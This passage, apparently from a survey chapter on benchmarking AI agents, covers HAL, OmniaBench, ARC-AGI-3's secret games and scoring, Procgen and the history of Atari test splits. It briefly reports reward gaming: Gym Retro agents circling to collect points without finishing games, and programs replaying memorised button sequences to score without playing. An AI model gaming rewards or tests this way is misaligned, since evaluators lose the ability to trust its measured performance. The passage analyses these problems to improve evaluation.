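For language-model agents, *AgentBench* (2023) was an early broad test, with eight environments and 27 models. More recently, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 benchmarks for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) and selected nine, in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They left out cybersecurity because those benchmarks were hard to integrate. In the original round (2025), they made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or a little under two dollars per run. They ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort, which is how much text a model may generate to think before it acts.

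Several of the results would have been easy to get wrong on a single benchmark. More reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a researcher using one benchmark could have reached either conclusion. On Online Mind2Web, a set of browsing tasks, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in the SeeAct harness, so ranking models in only one of them would have favoured one company.

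Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist harness with the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. It was cheaper than the specialised harness in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it lost in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who competes on a single benchmark therefore has a reason to specialise.

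HAL also shows how little attention each environment can get in a broad evaluation. On three of the benchmarks, the agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused the failures, but they leave doubt about what many of the zero scores mean. The team also paid for runs with a customer-service benchmark harness before discovering that it contained some of the benchmark's examples, and had to drop those results.

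### How much breadth adds to a ranking

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used 29,923 runs from HAL to estimate where the uncertainty in its rankings comes from. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models rather than advantages on particular tasks, benchmarks or harnesses. The projected reliability of a ranking of models was about 0.44 with all tasks from one benchmark, and 0.75 with the same number of tasks spread over nine. As with environments in the variance formula, an advantage specific to one benchmark stays in a model's score however many of that benchmark's tasks it attempts, but averages out over nine benchmarks.

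Running only some of the tasks from each benchmark makes broad testing much cheaper. Hardy and colleagues calculated that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while running everything costs more than $47,000.

These figures are projections from a statistical model that treats the nine benchmarks as draws from a larger family of similar ones. The resulting rankings are still imprecise, and for many pairs of neighbouring models the odds of either being better are close to even. Within a single benchmark, rankings of complete agents, each a model with its harness, already had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, so someone who wants an agent only for that kind of work has little to gain from the other eight.

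### One pool of tools and 354 domains

General AgentBench, from *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent the tools for all its tasks at once. The 496 tasks come from seven existing datasets in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and the agent has to work out from each request which tools it needs. In most evaluations, the agent can infer the type of task from its tools, since an agent with only a browser is meant to browse.

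Ten models attempted the same tasks in both settings, three times each. Most scores fell by 10% to 30% of their original value with the shared pool, and the ranking changed. With specialised tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.9, behind both of Google's Gemini 2.5 models (44.3 and 44.4). With the shared pool, it scored 37.0 and was ahead of both (30.5 and 32.4). GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to about two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the reasoning tasks dropped from 61.3 to 24.0.

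A few scores rose, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which went from 16.2 to 23.1 on a set of difficult web searches. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to tools borrowed from other domains. In one search task, an agent queried a catalogue of AI models directly instead of reading web pages about it. The experiment shows that scores from specialised settings can be misleading about how well an agent handles any kind of task. It does not distinguish a lack of generality from difficulty choosing from a long list of tools.

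*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has far more domains, with 354 kinds of work drawn from app stores, product documents and industry sources. For these, a language model wrote small simulated worlds in Python, with records, rules and tools, and then wrote tasks for them. Human annotators corrected the results. The full set has 1,431 tasks, and the leaderboard uses a harder subset of 644. Another model plays the user in conversations and judges most of the answers. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement on the task's checklist.

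Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest at 58.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.1%, GLM-5.2 at 56.8% and GPT-5.5 at 56.5%. With 644 tasks, the standard error of each score is about two points, so even this many tasks are too few to rank the top four.

### Near-copies

All of this arithmetic assumes that each new environment is an independent draw, which the environments in a large collection often are not. If one team writes them all with one program, a model that copes well with that program's style will do well everywhere. Let $r$ be the correlation between an agent's results in any two environments of the collection, relative to the population that the evaluator cares about. The first term of the variance becomes

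$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr),$$

which approaches $r\sigma_E^2$ as $n$ grows and never falls below it. With $r = 0.1$, a collection of 354 environments is worth about ten independent ones. If $\sigma_E$ is 20 points, the error cannot drop below 6.3.

The value 0.1 is only an illustration, but OmniaBench is open to the objection because one model, Qwen3.5-397B, generated its environments and tasks. That model scored only 41%, so it gained no obvious advantage from familiar material. When Shen and colleagues replaced the model that plays the user, the ranking of the three agents they checked did not change. These results don't show whether the 354 generated environments differ from one another as much as 354 real workplaces do.

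Hardy and colleagues offer evidence that adding similar tasks brings diminishing returns. With HAL's existing set of harnesses, unlimited tasks like the current ones would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the remaining uncertainty there came from the effect of the harness. This supports using small samples from many different sources rather than large collections of similar tasks. Scores on the Atari games are also correlated, so even a varied collection can contain fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

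### What an average conceals

GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.3 points apart overall on OmniaBench. On its 60 scheduling, allocation and optimisation problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 65% and GLM-5.2 solved 27%. On 200 tasks that the agent had to finish from a single request, GLM-5.2 led by 69% to 59%. The overall scores would therefore be a poor guide for a company that needs an agent to draw up staff rosters.

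A higher average can hide losses in the same way. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its success rate fell on 28 of those tasks. Some of those falls will be noise, since fewer than half of the changes, up or down, were statistically significant.

Pass-or-fail scoring also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details.

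Supporters of breadth can suggest publishing the results for each environment along with the average, but those results would be very imprecise, because the most efficient way to estimate an average is to run each environment only once or twice. In the example with 100 runs, the standard error for a single environment is 3.4 points if it is run twenty times and 10.6 if it is run twice. Publishing results by group, as OmniaBench does, is a reasonable compromise if the groups have enough tasks.

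### Why two large collections found few users

Two of the largest collections of environments came from OpenAI, and neither replaced the Atari games. Universe, released in December 2016, had more than a thousand environments, including browser games and web tasks. The agent saw the screen as pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse over a remote-desktop connection. Gym Retro, released in full in 2018, covered more than a thousand games for old consoles.

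The most likely reasons are practical, though they are inferred from how the software worked. Universe ran its programs in real time, so the 200 million frames that researchers often used to train an Atari agent would take about 39 days at 60 frames per second. An Atari emulator, by contrast, runs many times faster than the original console. Connection delays also made runs harder to repeat exactly, and OpenAI's announcement described only hundreds of the thousand environments as ready for reinforcement learning.

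Gym Retro solved the speed problem by using emulators, and OpenAI retired Universe in its favour. But researchers had to obtain the copyrighted game files themselves, so different groups could not simply download the same test. The reward signals had also received little scrutiny. OpenAI's release post showed agents circling in *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance* to collect points without finishing the game. The contest that accompanied the software used only the *Sonic the Hedgehog* series, so Gym Retro's best-known test was narrow.

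Both collections had many environments, but each one took a lot of work to use and few people had checked it. There was also no agreed subset on which everyone reported results. HAL's software addresses some of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues report that connecting a single benchmark could previously take a person a week, and that running one could take weeks because tasks ran one after another. A common interface and hundreds of virtual machines cut both to hours. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the chosen models in the same harness, which made the models hard to compare.

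## The case for tasks the designers have never seen

Adding environments averages out luck, but it doesn't stop designers from tuning their agents to environments they have already seen. A team that can download 354 environments can tune a harness to all of them, just as it could to 82 tasks. Some researchers therefore care less about the number of tasks than about whether designers could have tuned their agents to them.

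A small set of hidden tasks can measure an agent more accurately than a much larger set its designers could tune to. Suppose an agent would solve half of all the tasks in some population. Its score would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on 500 tasks and about 6.7 on 55. If tuning to the 500 tasks raised its score on them by eight points, that score's typical total error would be about 8.3 points, so the 55 hidden tasks would be the better guide. The two sets would be equally accurate if tuning added about 6.4 points.

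### How different the hidden tasks should be

Held-out tasks are tasks that played no part in building or choosing an agent. Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those its designers worked with. They specified what a benchmark should hold out at each of their four levels of generality, then counted how many of their 17 benchmarks did so.

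| Intended scope | What to hold out | Benchmarks that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as school mathematics | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight | The same task under new conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Work across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

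Only five of the 17 benchmarks qualified, even counting those whose makers had only announced a held-out set. Of the ten benchmarks with the broadest aims, one qualified.

The same agent can pass at one level of generality and fail at the next. An agent that writes good Python but cannot program in any other language is a failure only if someone presents it as a general programmer. STeP, the web agent with procedures written for WebArena's tasks, might have handled new questions about the same six websites, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that none of those procedures would have worked on new websites.

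They place the responsibility on benchmark makers, since it is easier to design a test without shortcuts than to inspect every agent for them. They are unsure whether work across domains needs a separate benchmark, because a collection of single-domain benchmarks might be enough. But holding out a domain would then mean building an agent without ever looking at one of those benchmarks, and nobody can enforce that if all the benchmarks are public.

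### Levels made by a program

The easiest way to get unseen tasks is to have a program make them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) does this with Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games first released in 2019. A program can generate a new level each time an agent starts one, choosing the layout, the look of the objects, and where and when enemies appear. Researchers can train an agent on a limited number of levels and test it on others.

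To find out how many levels an agent needs to generalise, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, using the same learning algorithm and 200 million steps each time. With small training sets, the agents did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Because few groups could repeat the whole experiment, Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard of 500 training levels, which is close to the point where agents begin to generalise. With 500 levels the gap was still large in most games, and in some it was small only because the agents did badly on both old and new levels.

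In another experiment, the agents always met the same levels in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. Their training scores rose steadily, and they became competent at the first several levels in most games. But when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Procgen detects memorisation by the agent, but it does much less about overfitting by the designers. The 16 games and their level generator are public, so a designer can try any number of learning rates on them. New levels of a known game are also the weakest kind of held-out material in Kapoor and colleagues' table. They vary only in the ways the programmers provided for, and none has a new rule, so an agent that has mastered 10,000 levels of one game may still fail at a game outside the 16.

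Defenders of generated levels can reply that anyone can read the generator's code to see what varies and what doesn't, which was also an advantage of Whiteson and colleagues' generalized domains. Once the generator exists, another thousand levels take almost no work to make. Researchers could also tune on some of the games and test on the rest, though with 16 games the test would be small.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

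The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, instead pays people to invent games and keeps most of them secret. It released its benchmark for agents, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by playing. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go" to test reasoning instead of knowledge.

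The foundation divides its 135 games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which show people what the benchmark is like;
- 55 semi-private games, on which it tests companies' models;
- 55 fully private games, which it uses in its annual competition.

The semi-private games are less secure because most leading models run only on their owners' servers, so testing one of these models sends the games to its owner. The designers also gave the private games many mechanics that the public ones lack, so they are holding out whole tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend for agents that should handle any task in a domain. The domain is still narrow, since all the games are small turn-based puzzles on a grid.

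Hidden games would add little if they were near-copies of one another. As a practical check, the foundation asks whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

### Scoring by number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time, a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Ten members of the public try each game. For level $l$, the human baseline $h_l$ is the middle action count among those who finished it (the third lowest if five did). If the agent needs $a_l$ actions, its credit is

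$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

up to a ceiling of 115%, and zero if it never finishes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, so blind trial and error earns very little. The foundation's printed formula applies the ceiling before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its explanation gives 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness on the public games.

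Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the human baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last. The weights add up to 15, and the score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%. The first term of the formula limits the score to the weighted share of completed levels, here 10/15, so that high efficiency on early levels cannot make up for failing to finish later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

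Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience of a game the agent needs, not how much computing it uses.

### Which harnesses the official ranking admits

Secret games do not prevent every kind of design overfitting. The ARC Prize Foundation distinguishes overfitting to particular games from overfitting to ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Anyone who knows the public games can overfit to them, as the foundation showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A company could overfit to ARC-AGI-3 games in general by training a model on thousands of imitation games or by writing strategies for such games into a harness. Its agent would then do well on hidden games without being any better at anything else.

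At launch, the foundation's official ranking therefore excluded custom harnesses. Each model got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation had also found in early trials that custom harnesses helped enormously on some games and not at all on others. It set up a separate community ranking for systems that used them.

OpenAI objected to how this worked in practice. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) compared the official test with one that used two of OpenAI's own settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, condensed long conversations. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepted that companies would then use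 different settings, if they reported both the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's testing policy now allows two harnesses and reports their results separately. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. Chollet's rule is sensible, since a memory feature that a company built for all its customers is part of the product people will use. The rule will be harder to apply if companies start developing such features with benchmarks like this one in mind.

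### Scores on secret and public games

The table gives the main official results, all on secret games. The December figures are those the foundation released on 4 December 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
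| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's competition is harder in one respect, because entries run without internet access on limited hardware. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. An entry by Frieder (2026), described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 in the standings shown during the contest. It ran on a single graphics card, and its agents learned each game only by keeping notes and scripts in files.

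The highest scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games come from custom harnesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and plans with it. Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran games that had scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the average somewhat.

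Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with the Schema harness and 7.8% on the secret games without it, so the difference between those scores can't be attributed to overfitting alone. Without Schema, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, which reduces the difference to 5.6 points. If scores varied by about 25 points from game to game, the standard error of a difference between 25 public and 55 secret games would be about six points, so the remaining gap could be chance.

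The gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty, and the foundation has changed its position on how hard the public games are. Its April 2026 report described them as easier than the private games. Its current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games, and the foundation expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Without an agreed measure of difficulty, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the two scores comes from overfitting.

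The recent scores on secret games are stronger evidence. Unless the games leaked, a model that completes nearly all of them on its first try must be working out their rules as it plays. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The results also don't show how much the companies' models had practised on similar puzzles.

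### Unfamiliar applications

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfamiliar tasks in professional software, which is closer to office work than games made of coloured squares. Its benchmark, GauntletBench, has 100 tasks, 20 in each of five web applications that other benchmarks rarely cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks rely heavily on vision and test whether an agent can follow events over time, understand graphics and reason in three dimensions. In June 2026, the best agent completed 19.1% of them, while people without expert training completed over 80%.

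These results show that success in familiar applications did not carry over to everything a person can do on a screen, but not how much of the shortfall came from unfamiliarity. Vysotskyi and colleagues chose new applications and neglected abilities at the same time, so poor vision may have caused the failures regardless of the software. One could test this by setting equally visual tasks in popular applications.

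GauntletBench's tasks are also new to designers only until they start using the benchmark, after which they can tune their agents to it. A secret set of tasks can stay useful for as long as it stays secret.

### How a secret set leaks

Designers can tune to tasks they have never seen if they can submit entries repeatedly, because chance inflates the best score among several equally good versions, as with the twenty harness variants. If chance moves a version's score on each game by a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of twelve versions on 55 games will on average score about 4.4 points above its true level, and the best of a hundred about 6.8. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries in the 2026 contests, an average of nearly twelve each.

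The standard remedy is a second secret set. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize ranked teams publicly on the semi-private set but chose the winners by their scores on the private one at the end, so a version that had been lucky on the first set had no advantage on the second. Selecting the top team out of thousands still favours luck, but each team has far fewer chances to benefit from it.

Testing a company's model poses a different problem, since the company receives the tasks. ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to keep the data, refuses to serve as a development tool, and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It acknowledges that some leakage may still happen. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private set is exposed. This makes sense if models normally score higher on the public games. But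 according to the policy, they normally score higher on the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3, so a leak there would widen the gap. The gap also closes without a leak once models score near 100% on both sets.

A secret task can also become familiar without leaking. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model receives the grids as arrays of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number. The foundation infers that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, until hardly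 any secret puzzle was new.

The foundation responded by making the secret games less like the public ones. That helps against training on copies of the public games, but companies still learn a little more about what kinds of games to expect each time a model is tested on the semi-private set. Replacing the benchmark every year is probably the stronger defence, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

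### Faults that outsiders cannot find

Users of *Terminal-Bench* found many of its faults because they could read the tasks. Nobody outside the foundation can read ARC-AGI-3's secret games, so a faulty one could lower everyone's score for years. *Schema* (2026), the paper about Zeng and colleagues' harness, reports results on only the 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use.

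The foundation uses several checks in place of outside auditing. It accepts a game only if at least two of the ten people who try it finish every level, so no accepted game is impossible. Programs also play each game at random for up to a million steps to find crashes and levels that an agent could pass by luck. Three outside academics review the testing policy, though not individual results. These checks would catch most of the faults that made *Terminal-Bench* tasks unsolvable, but not necessarily a scoring rule that favours some agents or a harness that handicaps them.

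The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about a harness, and OpenAI could investigate it with the public games and the foundation's published testing code. A good compromise is to keep the test tasks secret and publish everything else, including enough example tasks for outsiders to run the test themselves. The makers could also publish each secret set when they retire it, so that people could check old results, though too late to correct the ranking while it mattered.

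### What novelty costs

The ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio and wrote a game engine for ARC-AGI-3. Its developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. They tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts, and kept 135 of the games. Each tester received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, so the testers' fees alone came to at least $55,890. The next version will require much of this work again.

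Running the test is expensive too. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, according to ARC Prize. The same model at its highest reasoning setting cost $26,098 in the Standard harness. The policy is to use a single run, so luck affects the published scores.

Supporters can reply that, as with Harbor-Index, only one organisation has to pay to build the test. They can also combine methods, for instance by keeping a small secret set for rankings and letting researchers practise on cheap generated levels. The calculation with 55 tasks suggests that a small secret set can be useful, but it has to be new, and ARC-AGI-3's games were nearly solved within six months of release.

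## How the Atari games became a fixed test set

Researchers can hold out some public tasks by agreeing not to use them until a design is finished. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software for playing Atari games, came with such a rule in 2012. Five years later, researchers were following it only some of the time, and a random sample of games intended for one final test had become well known in the field.

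### Five games to tune on and fifty to test

The Atari 2600 had more than 500 games, and ALE could in principle run hundreds of them. To keep designers from fitting their methods to the test, Bellemare and colleagues proposed tuning each agent on a few training games and then running the finished version on unseen test games. Ideally each agent would get one attempt at the test games, with no changes afterwards.

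"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" applied its own procedure, with Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders as the training games and 50 randomly drawn games as the test set. On all 55 games, it compared five ways of representing a game as input to the same learning algorithm. One of these, DISCO, was designed to detect the objects on the screen. It first processed 36,000 screens from a game, removed the background, sorted the remaining shapes into at most ten classes and dropped the classes that rarely appeared. In Seaquest, for example, the classes should be things like fish, swimmers and submarines. During play, DISCO passed the objects' positions and speeds to the learning algorithm. A simpler method, BASS, recorded only which colours appeared in which parts of the screen, and in what combinations.

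DISCO did reasonably well on the training games, scoring 755 on Asterix, where BASS scored 860, and 239 on Space Invaders, where BASS scored 250. It often failed on the unseen games. It scored zero on Battle Zone, Enduro, River Raid, Time Pilot and Tutankham, where the other four methods all scored well above zero. Random button presses earned points on four of those five games. Over all 55 games, BASS did significantly better than DISCO on 48 and significantly worse on five.

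Someone who had seen only the training games might have kept DISCO as a respectable second choice. It is not a pure case of design overfitting, though, because it also scored lowest of the five methods on three of the five training games. We can't tell from the results whether its designers fitted its thresholds too closely to those games or whether looking for objects in this way simply fails on many screens. Either way, its weakness was mostly hidden on the training games and became clear on the test games.

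### From a random draw to a standard list

In the first deep Q-network paper, Mnih and colleagues reported results on seven games they described as popular: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Three of these were training games in the 2012 split, and the other four were test games. Mnih and colleagues described no separate set for tuning. They used the same settings for all seven games, with one exception. Their agent normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so they used every third frame for that game.

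A follow-up paper from the same group covered 49 games, made up of the five original training games and 44 of the 50 test games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) used the same 49 and added eight. The resulting 57 became the standard suite, so the field has ever since reported results on most of the randomly drawn test games, which Bellemare and colleagues had wanted researchers to use only once.

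Van Hasselt and his co-authors developed Double DQN to reduce DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of its actions. This happens for the same reason that the best of twenty equally good harness variants looks better than it is. Double DQN uses one copy of the network to choose an action and another to estimate its value.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning", which introduced Double DQN, argues that the games look and play so differently that good scores must come mainly from the learning algorithm, and that it is "not practically feasible to overfit the domain by relying only on tuning". Its own results suggest that tuning also matters. Atari papers usually convert each game's score to a scale on which a random player gets 0% and a human tester 100%. In a test that started each game from positions a human expert had reached, DQN's median over the 49 games was 47.5%. Double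 DQN reached 88.4% with DQN's settings, and three small adjustments, including less random exploration, raised that to 116.7%. The new algorithm added 41 points and the adjustments another 28. Tuning could not have replaced the learning algorithm, but it moved the median enough to change how two algorithms compare. The adjustments may also help on other games, but scores on the same suite cannot show whether they do.

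By 2017, hundreds of papers had used ALE. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that researchers were applying the split between training and test games inconsistently. Some chose settings using the entire suite, and others chose them separately for each game. They warned that methods could overfit to a set of only about 60 games and asked researchers to return to the split.

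The rule was probably hard to keep anyway. Each new paper had to report scores on the same games as earlier papers, or nobody could compare the results. Even a group that ran its own agent on the test games only once would have built on methods that had already scored well on those games.

### Agents that learned the buttons by heart

Besides the choice of games, ALE had a flaw that let agents score well without learning to play. The original console had no source of random numbers, and ALE started each game in the same state, so in almost all the games the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. An agent could find one good sequence and replay it without looking at the screen.

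In 2013, Mnih and colleagues noticed that a rival method, which evolved its networks over many generations, relied heavily on finding a fixed sequence that exploited the game. Its best Space Invaders game scored 1,720 points, while the best by their own method, DQN, scored 1,075. The team had DQN take a random action 5% of the time during testing, so that a memorised sequence would soon go wrong. Later researchers tried other remedies, such as having the agent do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start of each test game, or starting the game from positions taken from a human's game.

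To measure how much memorising could achieve, Machado and colleagues tested a program they called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the points each one earned, and replays the best so far with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

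Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the controls slightly unreliable. When the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the game carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out on the previous frame and $\varsigma$ is 0.25. A new action thus starts on time in three cases out of four. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, and the chance that the new action fails to start within those four is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen barely notices. For a memorised sequence the delays add up. If 20 changes of action all had to happen on exactly the right frame, the sequence would work about once in 315 attempts.

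Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on the five original training games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

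Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it fell to about the level of the random player in Bellemare and colleagues' tests, which scored 288 on Asterix and 156 on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell 11% on Asterix and little or not at all elsewhere.

The other remedies were weaker. Varying the start leaves the rest of the game predictable, so programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can ruin careful play. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can make it fall off.

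Like Procgen's generated levels, sticky actions guard against memorising by the agent but not against tuning by its designers.

### How much the rules changed the scores

Papers differed in how they measured an agent's score, as well as in how they handled lost lives. Many tested the agent at intervals during training and kept the best version. Van Hasselt and colleagues, for example, tested theirs after every million steps of a 50-million-step run. Machado and colleagues pointed out that the best score in a run is a biased estimate, and that reporting it hides any later collapse in performance. They proposed reporting the average of the last 100 training games instead.

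In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) measured how such rules affect a result. They retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for losing a life, as Machado and colleagues had recommended. They also replaced the usual human tester with world records, so that 100% meant matching the record. Rainbow's median fell from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop was nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. Because three rules changed at once and most games had only one training run, the drop can't be attributed to any one rule.

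Time limits caused similar confusion. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. The human scores usually used for comparison were also low. On the scale where they count as 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. *Learning to Play* describes a 2020 system that beat these scores on all 57 games, but an agent could do that and still score below the world records.

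### Settings that suit one set of games

The history of the split shows that researchers could overfit their designs to Atari. Two 2024 studies that ran many settings on many tasks give better evidence that settings depend on the tasks.

SimPLe had a short-lived win over Rainbow on a benchmark that allows two hours of play and uses 26 of the Atari games. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) criticises this selection because SimPLe's developers favoured games on which their own method did well. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that both versions of Rainbow may have been overtuned, the original to long training and its successor to short training.

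They varied 12 hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. They did this for two agents on the 26 games, with both two hours of play and 40 million frames (about 185 hours), and five runs per combination. In all they made about 108,000 training runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked its possible values by final score and checked whether the ranking held up when the agent, the game or the length of training changed. Their consistency score for a hyperparameter with $m$ possible values is

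$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} \frac{\max \text{rank}(x) - \min \text{rank}(x)}{m-1},$$

where the maximum and minimum are taken over the situations compared. If three learning rates come first, second and third in one game and third, second and first in another, their ranks move by 2, 0 and 2 places out of a possible 2, so the score is 2/3. A score of zero means that the ranking never changes.

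The best settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short training to long. For example, the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network, includes a small constant mainly to prevent numerical errors, yet the order of its best values switched between the two lengths of training. Settings carried over worst between games. Batch sizes, the number of stored experiences the agent learns from at a time, ranked in nearly opposite order in Kangaroo and Gopher.

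The scores exaggerate the contrast between these comparisons. The formula uses the highest and lowest rank over all the situations, so adding situations can raise the score but never lower it, and there were 26 games but only two agents and two lengths of training. If five values were ranked at random, without ties, the score would average 0.4 for two situations and almost 1 for 26. The individual results for games such as Kangaroo and Gopher are therefore better evidence than the scores, and they support Obando-Ceron and colleagues' conclusion that no single list of settings will do well in every game.

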